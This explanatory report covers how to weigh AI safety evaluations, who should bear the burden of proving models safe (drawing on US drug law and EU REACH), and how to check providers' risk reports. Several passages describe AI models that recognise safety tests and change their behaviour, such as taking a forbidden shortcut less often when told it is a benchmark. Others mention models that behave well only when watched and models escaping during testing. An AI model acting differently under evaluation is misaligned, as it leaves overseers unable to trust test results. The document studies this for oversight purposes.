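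The small provider is silent much more often, so its silence is much weaker evidence of a hazard. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely silence is when the model is hazardous than when it is safe. For the rich provider, silence is 3.5 times as likely when the model is hazardous (70% against 20%), but for the small one it is only about 1.06 times as likely (95% against 90%). The buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the small provider's silence. That provider's model still has a 10.5% chance of a serious hazard, which could be far too high for some uses.

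Suppose instead that somebody tests the small provider's model and will publish the result whatever it is. For simplicity, the chance of a hazard before the test is again 10%. The test detects 60% of hazards and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 40 of the 100 hazardous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones get a clean result, so the chance of a hazard after a clean result is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. A second clean result from an equally accurate test with unrelated blind spots would lower the chance to about 2%. Repeating the same test would lower it much less, because it would tend to miss the same hazards.

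With the same test, the argument from silence weakens when nobody knows whether a provider ran it. If a provider tests every model and publishes every clean result but no alarms, its silence means that the test raised an alarm, and the chance of a hazard is 40%. If it tests only half its models, chosen without regard to their safety, silence means either an alarm or no test, and the chance falls to about 14%. A buyer can tell these cases apart by asking "Did you run this test?", provided the answer is truthful.

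Nobody knows the real publication rates, and the result is sensitive to them. If the rich provider published evaluations for only 50% of its safe models, its silence would mean a 13% chance of a hazard instead of 28%. The calculation is still useful because it leads a buyer to ask whether this provider would probably have published a good result.

### What a clean result leaves open

In the example, 40 of the 100 hazardous models pass the test. The detection rate of real tests is unknown, and there are several reasons to think it may be low.

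An evaluation can suffer from weak elicitation, which means it fails to bring out everything a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute starts with quick automated tests and moves to manual work and expert attacks if the results are surprising. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a model that looks harmless in the quick tests may never get the thorough ones. The institute considers it an open question when a quick test can replace a slow one.

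A clean result also covers only the risks the testers looked for. The institute found that a model's scores can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one isn't enough to judge how much the model could help an attacker in another. A clean result on hacking is even weaker evidence about biological risks. The buyer's estimate for untested risks stays at the original 10%, or whatever it was at the start.

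Another reason is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This is no longer confined to the leading American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the research group Neo Research had found signs of it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. In one scenario, the DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

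Awareness matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Within days, peralice (2026) tested it on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut, and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The study covered a single task and took a few days, and peralice called it very tentative.

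If a similar effect reduced the detection rate in the invented example from 60% to 20%, a clean result would lower the chance of a hazard only from 10% to 9%, so the buyer would learn almost nothing from the test they had paid for.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. The OpenAI researchers studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

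Test results can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Clean results are most doubtful when the test's purpose is obvious, because a model that recognises the purpose may do better than it would in real use. A buyer should give more weight to a clean result if the testers compared it with the model's behaviour in real use, or at least checked the model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test.

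The UK AI Security Institute doesn't think independent tests can yet certify a system as safe, which is unsurprising given these limits. A provider that cites the institute's tests as proof of safety claims more than the institute does.

### Which gaps should worry a decision-maker

The most worrying gap is a result that a capable provider used to publish and has dropped without explanation. The provider has already shown that it can run the test and is willing to report the result, which rules out most innocent explanations. It is nearly as worrying if a provider confirms that it ran a test but won't show the result to anyone outside the company, even in confidence. Fear of helping attackers is a good reason to keep a biological test result out of a system card, but not to keep it from a government institute with the right clearances.

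Relying on an evaluation of an earlier version is more concerning the more the model has changed since. If the new model is much more capable or has new tools, a clean result for the old one is weak evidence that the new one is safe, especially if the old one was close to a danger threshold. If the provider has only fixed a minor fault, the old result probably still holds.

A provider's refusal to give evaluators access is more worrying for a popular model than for an obscure one, because outsiders would otherwise probably have tested the popular one by now. It is also more worrying when the provider turns down every evaluator and every form of access than when it has a specific objection to one of them. Terms of service that ban testing are weaker evidence about a particular model, because a company usually applies the same terms to all its models, safe or not.

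A small provider's silence about safety evaluations, or a lack of outside interest in a little-used model, is hardly evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. A decision-maker then has to judge the model by what it can do, what it will have access to and how much harm a failure could cause. If an agent can make payments from a company's bank account, that access may be reason enough to want a test, even if nobody has hidden anything.

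## Deciding who has to prove what

People who agree that an agent should be tested can still disagree about who should supply the test. The law could require the provider to show that an agent is safe before selling it, or it could let the provider keep selling the agent until a regulator, a researcher or an injured customer shows that it is dangerous.

### The case for a provider burden

The provider usually knows most about its model. It has the training records, earlier checkpoints and user complaints, and it can switch off the filters for a test without asking anyone. An outsider has to negotiate for each of these, so the same test is harder for an outsider to run. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy can make it impossible for anyone else to check their safety claims.

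Knowledge of the training process may become more important as models improve. A tester who sees only a model's answers may have to catch a capable system that is hiding something. The developer may be able to show that its training gave the model no reason to hide anything. Preventing deception could be easier than detecting it, and only the developer has the evidence that its training prevented deception.

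The provider also earns the money from a release, while much of the risk falls on other people. A criminal who uses an AI system to rob a bank's customers harms people who never agreed to the system's terms of service. But providers don't collect all the benefits either. If a model saves its users far more than they pay for it, expensive tests may lead the provider to drop a product that was worth having.

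Courts could instead make companies pay for harm after it happens. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The same reasoning could count against an AI company that skipped a cheap and obvious test, even if its competitors skipped it too.

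In a lawsuit, the injured person normally has to prove the case, often with documents that only the company has. A company also can't pay damages worth more than everything it owns. The United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but an accident could cause more damage than that. Lawsuits therefore work better for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes. For catastrophes, somebody has to judge the evidence beforehand.

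The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. If a product stays on sale until somebody proves it dangerous, its provider may lose a lot by testing it thoroughly and gain very little. A provider that has to show the product is safe before selling it has a reason to test it.

### Affirmative safety

Affirmative safety requires a developer to show that its risks are below set limits before it proceeds. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) worked out how this rule could apply to AI systems powerful enough to endanger whole societies.

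The regulator would first list the risks and set a limit for each. In the proposal's example, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security and the loss of human control over AI. It is 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and for misinformation that threatens democracy, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power.

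The developer would then have to present technical evidence of three kinds:

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from what the model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps to train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice.
- **Cognitive evidence** comes from inside the model. Testers might prepare 100 models that give identical answers, some of which behave well only when they think somebody is watching. The developer would have to pick those out by examining their internal workings.
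- **Developmental evidence** comes from how the developer built the model. Ideally it would include a mathematical proof that the method produces systems that stay within certain bounds.

The developer would also have to show that its organisation is fit to handle the model. It would need security that prevents thieves from copying the model, staff who take safety concerns seriously, and an emergency plan, possibly including a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment. The regulator would review all this and decide whether the risks were under the limits. If the developer couldn't show that they were, it couldn't go ahead.

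Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk. It recommends that development stop when the risks are unacceptable, but it lets companies decide when that is.

Wasil and colleagues call the numbers in their proposal illustrative, and they do need more work. In nuclear power, which inspired much of the proposal, a reactor design has to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, but the proposed AI limits have no time period. The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If 100 models each carried a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

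A more serious problem was that much of the evidence did not exist. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on models' internal mechanisms had not produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. A developer would have had to rely mainly on behavioural tests, which a model might recognise as tests.

### Whether outside evaluators shift the burden

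In 2023, when only a few outside groups evaluated AI models, some people in AI safety suggested letting companies deploy any model in which the evaluators had found nothing wrong. Others objected that this treated every model as safe unless a small team proved otherwise, so a company could go ahead if the team ran out of time. The critics wanted developers to present evidence of safety and a government body to review it. Evaluators would still look for dangers, much as independent scientists study the side effects of medicines without deciding which ones go on sale.

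Some campaigners argue that evaluators do more harm than good. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The campaigners think this is reason enough to stop development until companies show that their work is safe. Evaluators instead assume that development continues unless somebody demonstrates a particular danger, so the public and charities end up paying to look for it. The campaigners also know of no model that a company had to hold back because of an outside evaluation, and they would rather spend the money on getting a law passed.

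Defenders of the evaluators reply that evaluators did not create this default. In common-law countries, companies may generally sell a new product until legislators decide otherwise, and somebody has to persuade them. A law that requires tests is easier to pass when the tests already exist. Evaluators develop those tests and train people to run them, and a regulator could use both to make providers prove that their models are safe.

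The defenders are right about where the default came from, and a regulator with no tests could hardly judge a provider's evidence. But the critics have a point about what happens after a bad result. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the latest AI Safety Index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. If neither the law nor the company's policy requires a response to a bad result, the evaluator can only publish it and hope somebody acts.

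### Objections to a provider burden

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will be safe in every situation, so some critics think a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban. They accept that such a duty makes sense when experts can already tell safe products from unsafe ones, but they say nobody can do this for advanced AI.

The usual reply is that a regulator should ask for evidence that meets a set standard, not mathematical proof, just as no aircraft maker proves that a plane will never crash. This reply holds as long as somebody can meet the standard. If no accepted method can show that the risk of losing control of a model is below 1 in 100,000, a limit set at that level effectively bans the model. A regulator should therefore publish the evidence it would accept and check whether any developer could produce it. If none could for some very dangerous capability, supporters of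 the limit should openly defend it as a ban on that capability.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply such a system. It also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Those devices have a stated medical purpose that the regulator can test, whereas a model that can write poetry, find software flaws and discuss virology has no single purpose.

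Others worry that only rich companies could afford to comply. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, which would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a university spin-off out of business.

Mistral, which develops open-weight models and received a failing grade in the index, told Axios that this approach also penalises open-source efforts. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It warned of a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and argued that open models under independent scrutiny were the check on that power.

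Outsiders can test open models more easily. Mistral's worry about decisions behind closed doors is a good reason not to leave safety to the companies' own judgement, and a public standard would also bind Mistral's closed competitors. But the argument about controls applies only to customers who want controls. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack will remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. An open-weight provider should therefore have to show what its model can do without safeguards, while a closed provider can rely partly on its filters.

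A strict rule in one country might also let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Applying the rule to every model sold in that country, including foreign ones, would protect domestic companies from being undercut at home, but it could not stop a foreign company from developing a dangerous model and selling it in other countries.

The best-supported objection is that while a provider gathers evidence, people go without a product that may have been safe all along. Medicines are the obvious case for estimating the harm from this delay, because the United States moved the burden of proof to manufacturers long ago and economists have studied the results.

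### What American drug law shifted

The change took more than half a century. According to an official history, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a 1906 law required the government to show that a drug's label was false or misleading before it could take the drug off the market. From 1912 the government could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if it proved that the seller intended to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. A jury found in his favour even after the government showed it the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract.

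In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine with a poisonous ingredient, killed 107 people. The next year Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But the default still favoured manufacturers, because a drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied if the FDA did not object (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*).

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. It was already on sale in Canada and 20 European and African countries when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, judged the company's safety data incomplete and refused to approve it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The 1938 law kept it off the American market only because Kelsey resisted pressure from the company, and the drug could have gone on sale if she had let the review deadline pass.

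Congress changed the default and the standard of proof in 1962. New drugs now needed explicit approval from the FDA, which had 180 days to evaluate each application. Manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe and also that it worked, with evidence from well-controlled studies. They also had to report harmful effects that appeared later.

Thousands of drugs were already on sale, as thousands of AI models are now. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes how 30 expert panels reviewed about 3,400 formulations approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. They found only 12% effective for everything the manufacturers claimed. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reports that about 2,225 of the products, or 65%, had been found effective for at least one use by 1984.

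The panels finished in 1969, but a few cases are still open. The FDA lets those drugs stay on the market until it decides. This avoided sudden shortages, but it also let manufacturers keep selling products without meeting the new standard. A law that moved the burden of proof for AI models already in use would need a deadline.

### What the drug rules cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the 1962 law greatly reduced the number of new drugs. The number of drugs introduced that were based on a new chemical fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to about 16 a year in 1963–1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Other economists have suggested additional causes for the decline, so the law may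 not account for all of it.

Drug manufacturers already had to prove safety under the 1938 law, although Peltzman's study of the 1962 changes is often quoted against any such duty. The study compares the cost of those changes mainly with the money saved on drugs that didn't work. An AI rule confined to safety would require proof closer to what the 1938 law required, although it would probably need the 1962 default, which kept a drug off the market until the regulator approved it. The study is therefore good evidence that a demanding approval system can delay useful products, but much weaker evidence about what a safety rule alone would cost.

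Later reforms suggest that regulators can shorten the delay while still requiring manufacturers to prove safety. Meadows explains that since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has had targets for how quickly it reviews drugs. For serious illnesses, the agency can approve a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, provided the manufacturer confirms the benefit afterwards. *Peltzman Revisited*, a newer economic study, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Much of the downside of making AI providers prove safety seems to depend on how fast the regulator works.

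### "No data, no market"

The European Union's chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, moved the burden in a different way. Manufacturers, importers and businesses that use chemicals must ensure that these do not harm people or the environment. The law's best-known article, *No data, no market*, forbids companies to make or sell a chemical in the EU before registering it. There are exceptions, including for polymers, the large molecules in plastics.

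Registration requires companies to supply evidence but not to convince anyone that it is good enough. EEB and HEAL (2022), two environmental and health campaign groups, complained that the law did not let the EU's chemicals agency judge the quality of the data at registration, and that chemicals therefore reached the market without proper safety data. Regulators may examine a file later, but by then the product is on sale. A law that only required AI providers to file a system card would have the same weakness.

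| Law | Who has to supply evidence | What the evidence concerns | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1906 | The government | False or misleading labels | The drug stays on sale |
| US drug law of 1938 | The manufacturer | Safety | The drug can go on sale after 60 days |
| US drug law of 1962 | The manufacturer | Safety and effectiveness, from controlled studies | The drug stays off the market |
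| REACH | The manufacturer or importer | Hazards and safe use | The chemical can go on sale once registered |

Even a simple duty to register needs enforcement. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (January 2026) reported that one in three substances in the imported mixtures inspectors checked were unregistered. The checks were targeted, so the share among all imports may well be lower.

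The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) put the cost of the first two rounds of registration at €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, against a forecast of €1.7 billion. It estimated the potential benefits at €50 billion for health over 30 years and another €50 billion for the environment over 25 years. On these figures, the law's benefits far outweigh its costs. But the Commission was assessing a law it had proposed, and it admitted that most of the data needed to measure the benefits were missing.

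It had firmer figures for nine restrictions on particular chemicals, which brought estimated benefits of more than €380 million a year at a cost of about €170 million. For restrictions, however, public authorities have to make the case against a chemical. The best-measured benefits of REACH therefore come from the part of the law where the state bears the burden of proof, although companies' registration data can help the authorities decide which chemicals to investigate.

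In its account of the Commission's review, EUbusiness mentions concerns that small firms are vulnerable, and the Commission asked for more guidance and support for them. The law helped them by charging them lower fees and by making companies that registered the same chemical share their data. It also started with the chemicals sold in the largest quantities. Companies had until 2010 to register existing substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and until 2013 or 2018 for smaller amounts.

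### Where the comparisons fail

A drug stays the same after approval, but a provider can replace the model behind a product in an afternoon. Requiring full approval for every change would stop providers from fixing faults quickly, while exempting all changes would let them win approval for one model and sell another. Regulators would need a way to decide which changes require new evidence, and the drug and chemicals laws offer little help with this.

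Drug trials can also measure harm directly. If a medicine damages the liver in one patient in 500, a large trial will probably reveal it. Nobody can run a trial to see how often a model helps someone start an epidemic, so the evidence has to be indirect. A model, unlike a pill, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Other differences between drugs and AI strengthen the case for putting the burden of proof on providers. A patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit and can give informed consent, but victims of an AI-assisted attack neither expected a benefit nor agreed to the risk. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a manufacturer can recall a drug. A rule modelled on "no data, no market" would also miss dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, such as the model escaping during testing or a thief copying it.

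### A rule for weighing harm against delay

How much risk to accept depends on what there is to gain. Let B be the benefit of approving a product if it is safe, H the net loss if it is not, and p the chance of serious harm. If refusing the product brings neither gain nor loss, approval is worth on average

(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is above zero when

p < B ÷ (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 19, the limit is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The model in the invented example has a 10% chance of a serious hazard, so the regulator should refuse it without a test. The case for refusal is stronger if a rich provider's silence has raised the chance to 28%. A clean test result that lowers the chance to 4.7% only just justifies approval.

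The formula can also be used to value further tests. Suppose 1,000 such models come up for approval and 100 are hazardous. Approving them all would bring 900 in benefits and 1,900 in losses, so refusing them all would be better. With the imperfect test from the same example, the regulator would approve 810 safe models and 40 hazardous ones, for a net gain of 810 − 760 = 50.

A second, equally accurate test with different blind spots would reduce these numbers to 729 safe models and 16 hazardous ones, for a net gain of 729 − 304 = 425. It would keep another 81 safe models off the market, but would still be worth running unless the test and the delay together reduced the net gain by more than 375. If H were 1 instead of 19, however, approving all 1,000 models untested would be better than using one test, with a net gain of 900 − 100 = 800 rather than 810 − 40 = 770.

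Under this rule, a proposed limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if the loss would be about 100,000 times the benefit. That is plausible for a model that could help start a pandemic, but absurd for one that recommends films.

People will disagree about B and H, especially when H includes human extinction. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Anyone who thinks harming a bystander is worse than disappointing a customer should give H more weight.

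A regulator can also reduce H instead of waiting for p to fall. Suppose the provider releases the model only to approved customers, with close monitoring, and this halves the benefit to 0.5 but cuts the possible loss to 2. The limit then rises from 5% to 20%, and the untested model with a 10% chance of a hazard becomes acceptable. As with early approval of a cancer drug, some people would benefit while the provider collected better evidence.

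### When the burden decides the outcome

The formula needs a value for p, and the parties will rarely agree on one. Suppose the limit is 5% and the evidence supports only a range:

| Chance of serious harm, on the evidence | Provider has to show it is below 5% | Regulator has to show it is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | On sale | On sale |
| 20% to 30% | Off sale | Off sale |
| 1% to 30% | Off sale | On sale |

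The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is so thin that the range runs from well below the limit to well above it. Many AI agents are probably in this position, because few have documented outside tests. Better evidence would settle more cases regardless of who had the burden.

Thin evidence alone doesn't show whether a model should be allowed or blocked by default. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a mistaken approval could be disastrous, so the provider should have to reduce the uncertainty about its risks before release. For an app that suggests recipes, a mistaken refusal would probably do more harm than a mistaken approval, so it makes sense to leave the app on sale until somebody finds a problem. If two parties could each reduce the uncertainty, the duty should fall on the one that can do so more easily, which is usually the provider.

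### Dividing the burden

No single party can answer every question about an AI product. OpenAI can't know which accounts a customer will connect to an agent, and the customer can't inspect OpenAI's training data. A sensible rule would therefore make each responsible for the questions it is best placed to answer.

| Question | Who should supply the evidence | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The provider | No general release if the possible harm is severe |
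| Are the provider's tests sound? | An outside evaluator, with access from the provider | Treat the results as the provider's own claim |
| Is this use safe, with these tools and permissions? | The deployer | Restrict what the product can do |
| How much risk is acceptable, and what evidence counts? | The state | Providers can't know what they have to show |

The provider should pay for outside evaluation, ideally through a body that chooses the evaluator. The evaluator should have to report what it tested and what it couldn't, but it should not have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the evaluator runs out of time, the provider still has to prove that the model is safe.

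Deployers should share the burden of proof because providers would otherwise have to foresee every use. REACH similarly places duties on businesses that use chemicals as well as on those that make them. But providers should not be able to pass on problems that only they can fix. According to Kierans and colleagues, a nuclear power operator that fails to put adequate security in place stays liable for the harm others then cause. Likewise, an AI provider with weak safeguards should not escape responsibility by blaming a customer or a criminal.

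Besides setting limits, the state may need to run tests that involve classified information, and it should bear the burden of proof when it wants to restrict a low-risk product. Otherwise a regulator could block harmless software by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

Small companies that adapt an existing model could rely on tests of the original and supply evidence only about their own changes. They would have to test the safeguards again, because adapting a model can easily remove them. Makers of generic drugs have had a similar option since 1984. They can rely on the original manufacturer's trials if they show that their version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate.

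The burden of proof should also grow with a model's capability and number of users. A new capability, such as skill in designing viruses, can raise the possible loss much more than the benefit and so lower the acceptable risk. More users may raise the loss and the benefit in proportion, which leaves the acceptable risk unchanged. But a test costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million, and its results protect far more people when the product is widely used. Wide use is therefore a reason to demand better evidence even when the acceptable risk stays the same.

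The EU's AI Act already uses both ideas. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of major market impact. Both thresholds are easy to check, but a small model trained for biology could fall below them and still help someone make a weapon. A regulator therefore also needs the power to demand evidence when a test reveals a dangerous capability.

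## Checking the evidence a provider offers

If providers have to show what their models can do and whether the safeguards hold, somebody has to check what they submit. That may be a regulator with specialist staff, or a buyer with a free afternoon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages, and someone who starts at page one may remember how many tests there were better than what they found. It is quicker to look for seven things:

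1. Find the claim, meaning the sentence the provider wants people to believe. It should name a version, a harm and a group of users. "We tested extensively for biological risk" makes no claim about the risk.
2. Find the threshold, the level of ability or risk that the provider would treat as too high. Check whether the provider set it before seeing the results.
3. Find the test that bears on the claim, and check which safeguards were on when the testers ran it.
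4. Work out the step from the result to the claim. Ask what result would have led the provider to the opposite conclusion.
5. List the remaining doubts, starting with those the provider admits.
6. Look for an outside review, and check the reviewer's access, funding and control over publication.
7. Find out what the provider did about bad findings, including those that outsiders reported.

A clear threshold changes what readers need to check. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human help, it can discover new vulnerabilities in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to meet this definition. The terms "many" and "well-protected" are open to argument, but once OpenAI had conceded that Astra met the threshold, readers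 no longer needed to study its hacking scores for reassurance and instead had to check whether its safeguards were good enough.

### When the results don't support the conclusion

Providers left out the fourth item on the list more often than any other in 2025. That spring OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. It published the results of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold, without explaining how the results supported that decision or what scores would have changed it.

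Critics found similar gaps in the evidence from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model did not yet consistently help people through the key stages of making a weapon. The company did not compare the scores with those of human experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests led to that conclusion.

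The companies may have been right, because a model can beat virologists on written questions and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. But that argument needs evidence, and the reports didn't provide it.

The critics also suspected that the companies had underestimated their models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better prompts and tools, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's original result could not have shown that. Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

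The leading companies now often concede that a model may be dangerous without safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra and, for biology, with GPT-5.4. A company that concedes this is no longer tempted to explain away a high score, and the dispute shifts to the safeguards.

Anthropic has also begun to publish written arguments about risk and to invite criticism of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company concluded that the risk of its models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It released the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Some readers saw the report as the first document from a developer that resembled a safety case.

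Providers' safety arguments still sometimes lack adequate support. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the risk of AI automating research and development, and found that the text did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review to take account of them. Critics made much the same complaint in 2025, but they had to work from the outside and hope for an answer, so the exchange with METR was progress.

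### Missing details

A reader can't judge whether a test result supports a provider's claim without knowing how the test worked. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured how much of this information three companies gave. They used STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse. Its criteria include the danger a test relates to, the grading, the prompts and tools, and the comparison with human performance.

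The three reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Reed and colleagues compared them on 23 criteria. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven. None gave a sample question, fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

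Small omissions in a provider's report can hide a large difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, which suggested that o3 was no better at the task. But OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

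SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might make the test too easy to show a difference between the two models. It clearly explained in the same report how it had altered a different test, so it knew how to write such a warning.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of these tests, which favors the model, but the comparison is still far more informative than one between Gemini models alone. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't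 tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

All three reports appeared before STREAM existed. The checklist measures how fully a company describes a test, so a high score doesn't show that the test was good. For most of the tests, two researchers scored the report separately, and the team sent its findings to the companies before finishing. For a buyer, the checklist is mainly useful as a source of questions. The most useful one is probably "What result would have made you decide differently?", because a provider that has thought about its threshold can answer it in an email.

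### Testing with and without safeguards

A model can look safe in one test and unsafe in another if the testers switched off its safeguards for only one of them, so a reader needs both results.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies reported test results only with safeguards on or only with them off. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic gave results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but none with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 had only results with safeguards on. Meta offered little more than a sentence on Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

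The researchers then tried both kinds of test on four models. They measured dangerous chemical knowledge with questions too mild to set off any filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone planning an attack might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemical knowledge | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
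| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Both knowledge scores and compliance rates were needed to tell the three models apart. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores but different compliance rates, while o1 and Gemini had similar compliance rates but o1 scored higher on knowledge. A thief who copied o1 and removed its safeguards would therefore have gained a more knowledgeable model than one who did the same with Gemini.

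Bowen and colleagues chose limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance as an illustration, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. The models they tested are old, and a real decision would need better limits. Even a compliance rate under 15% isn't reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 10% chance of complying with each request, independently, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A provider should therefore report how its safeguards perform against persistent attackers as well as against single requests.

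### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The developer starts with the claim it wants to make and divides it into the narrower claims that would have to be true for it to hold, continuing until it can support each one with evidence. A reader can then challenge each claim separately.

A developer that claims "This model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" first has to define the terms of that claim. In this invented example, a novice is somebody with no laboratory training. Help is material if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of harmless practice tasks by at least 5 percentage points, compared with internet search alone. The model is the exact version on sale, with all its tools.

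| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The tasks cover every stage where a novice would need help | Review by outside biologists and security officials | A route to a weapon that nobody considered |
| B. Without safeguards, the model adds less than 5 points | A trial in which some novices use the model and others only search | Too few participants, or tasks unlike the real work |
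| C. The trial brought out the model's full ability | Expert coaching for participants, and a version that doesn't refuse | Better results when another team tries |
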